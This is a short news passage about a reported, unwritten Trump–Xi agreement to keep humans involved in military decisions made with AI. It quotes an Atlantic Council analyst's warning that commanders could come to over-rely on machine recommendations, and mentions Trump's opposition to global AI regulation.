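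Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that the promise appeared in no written statement. It would restrict how armies use AI rather than whether companies develop it, and it could matter a great deal if both armies kept to it. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. At a summit in Shenzhen during the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation to control or stifle AI.
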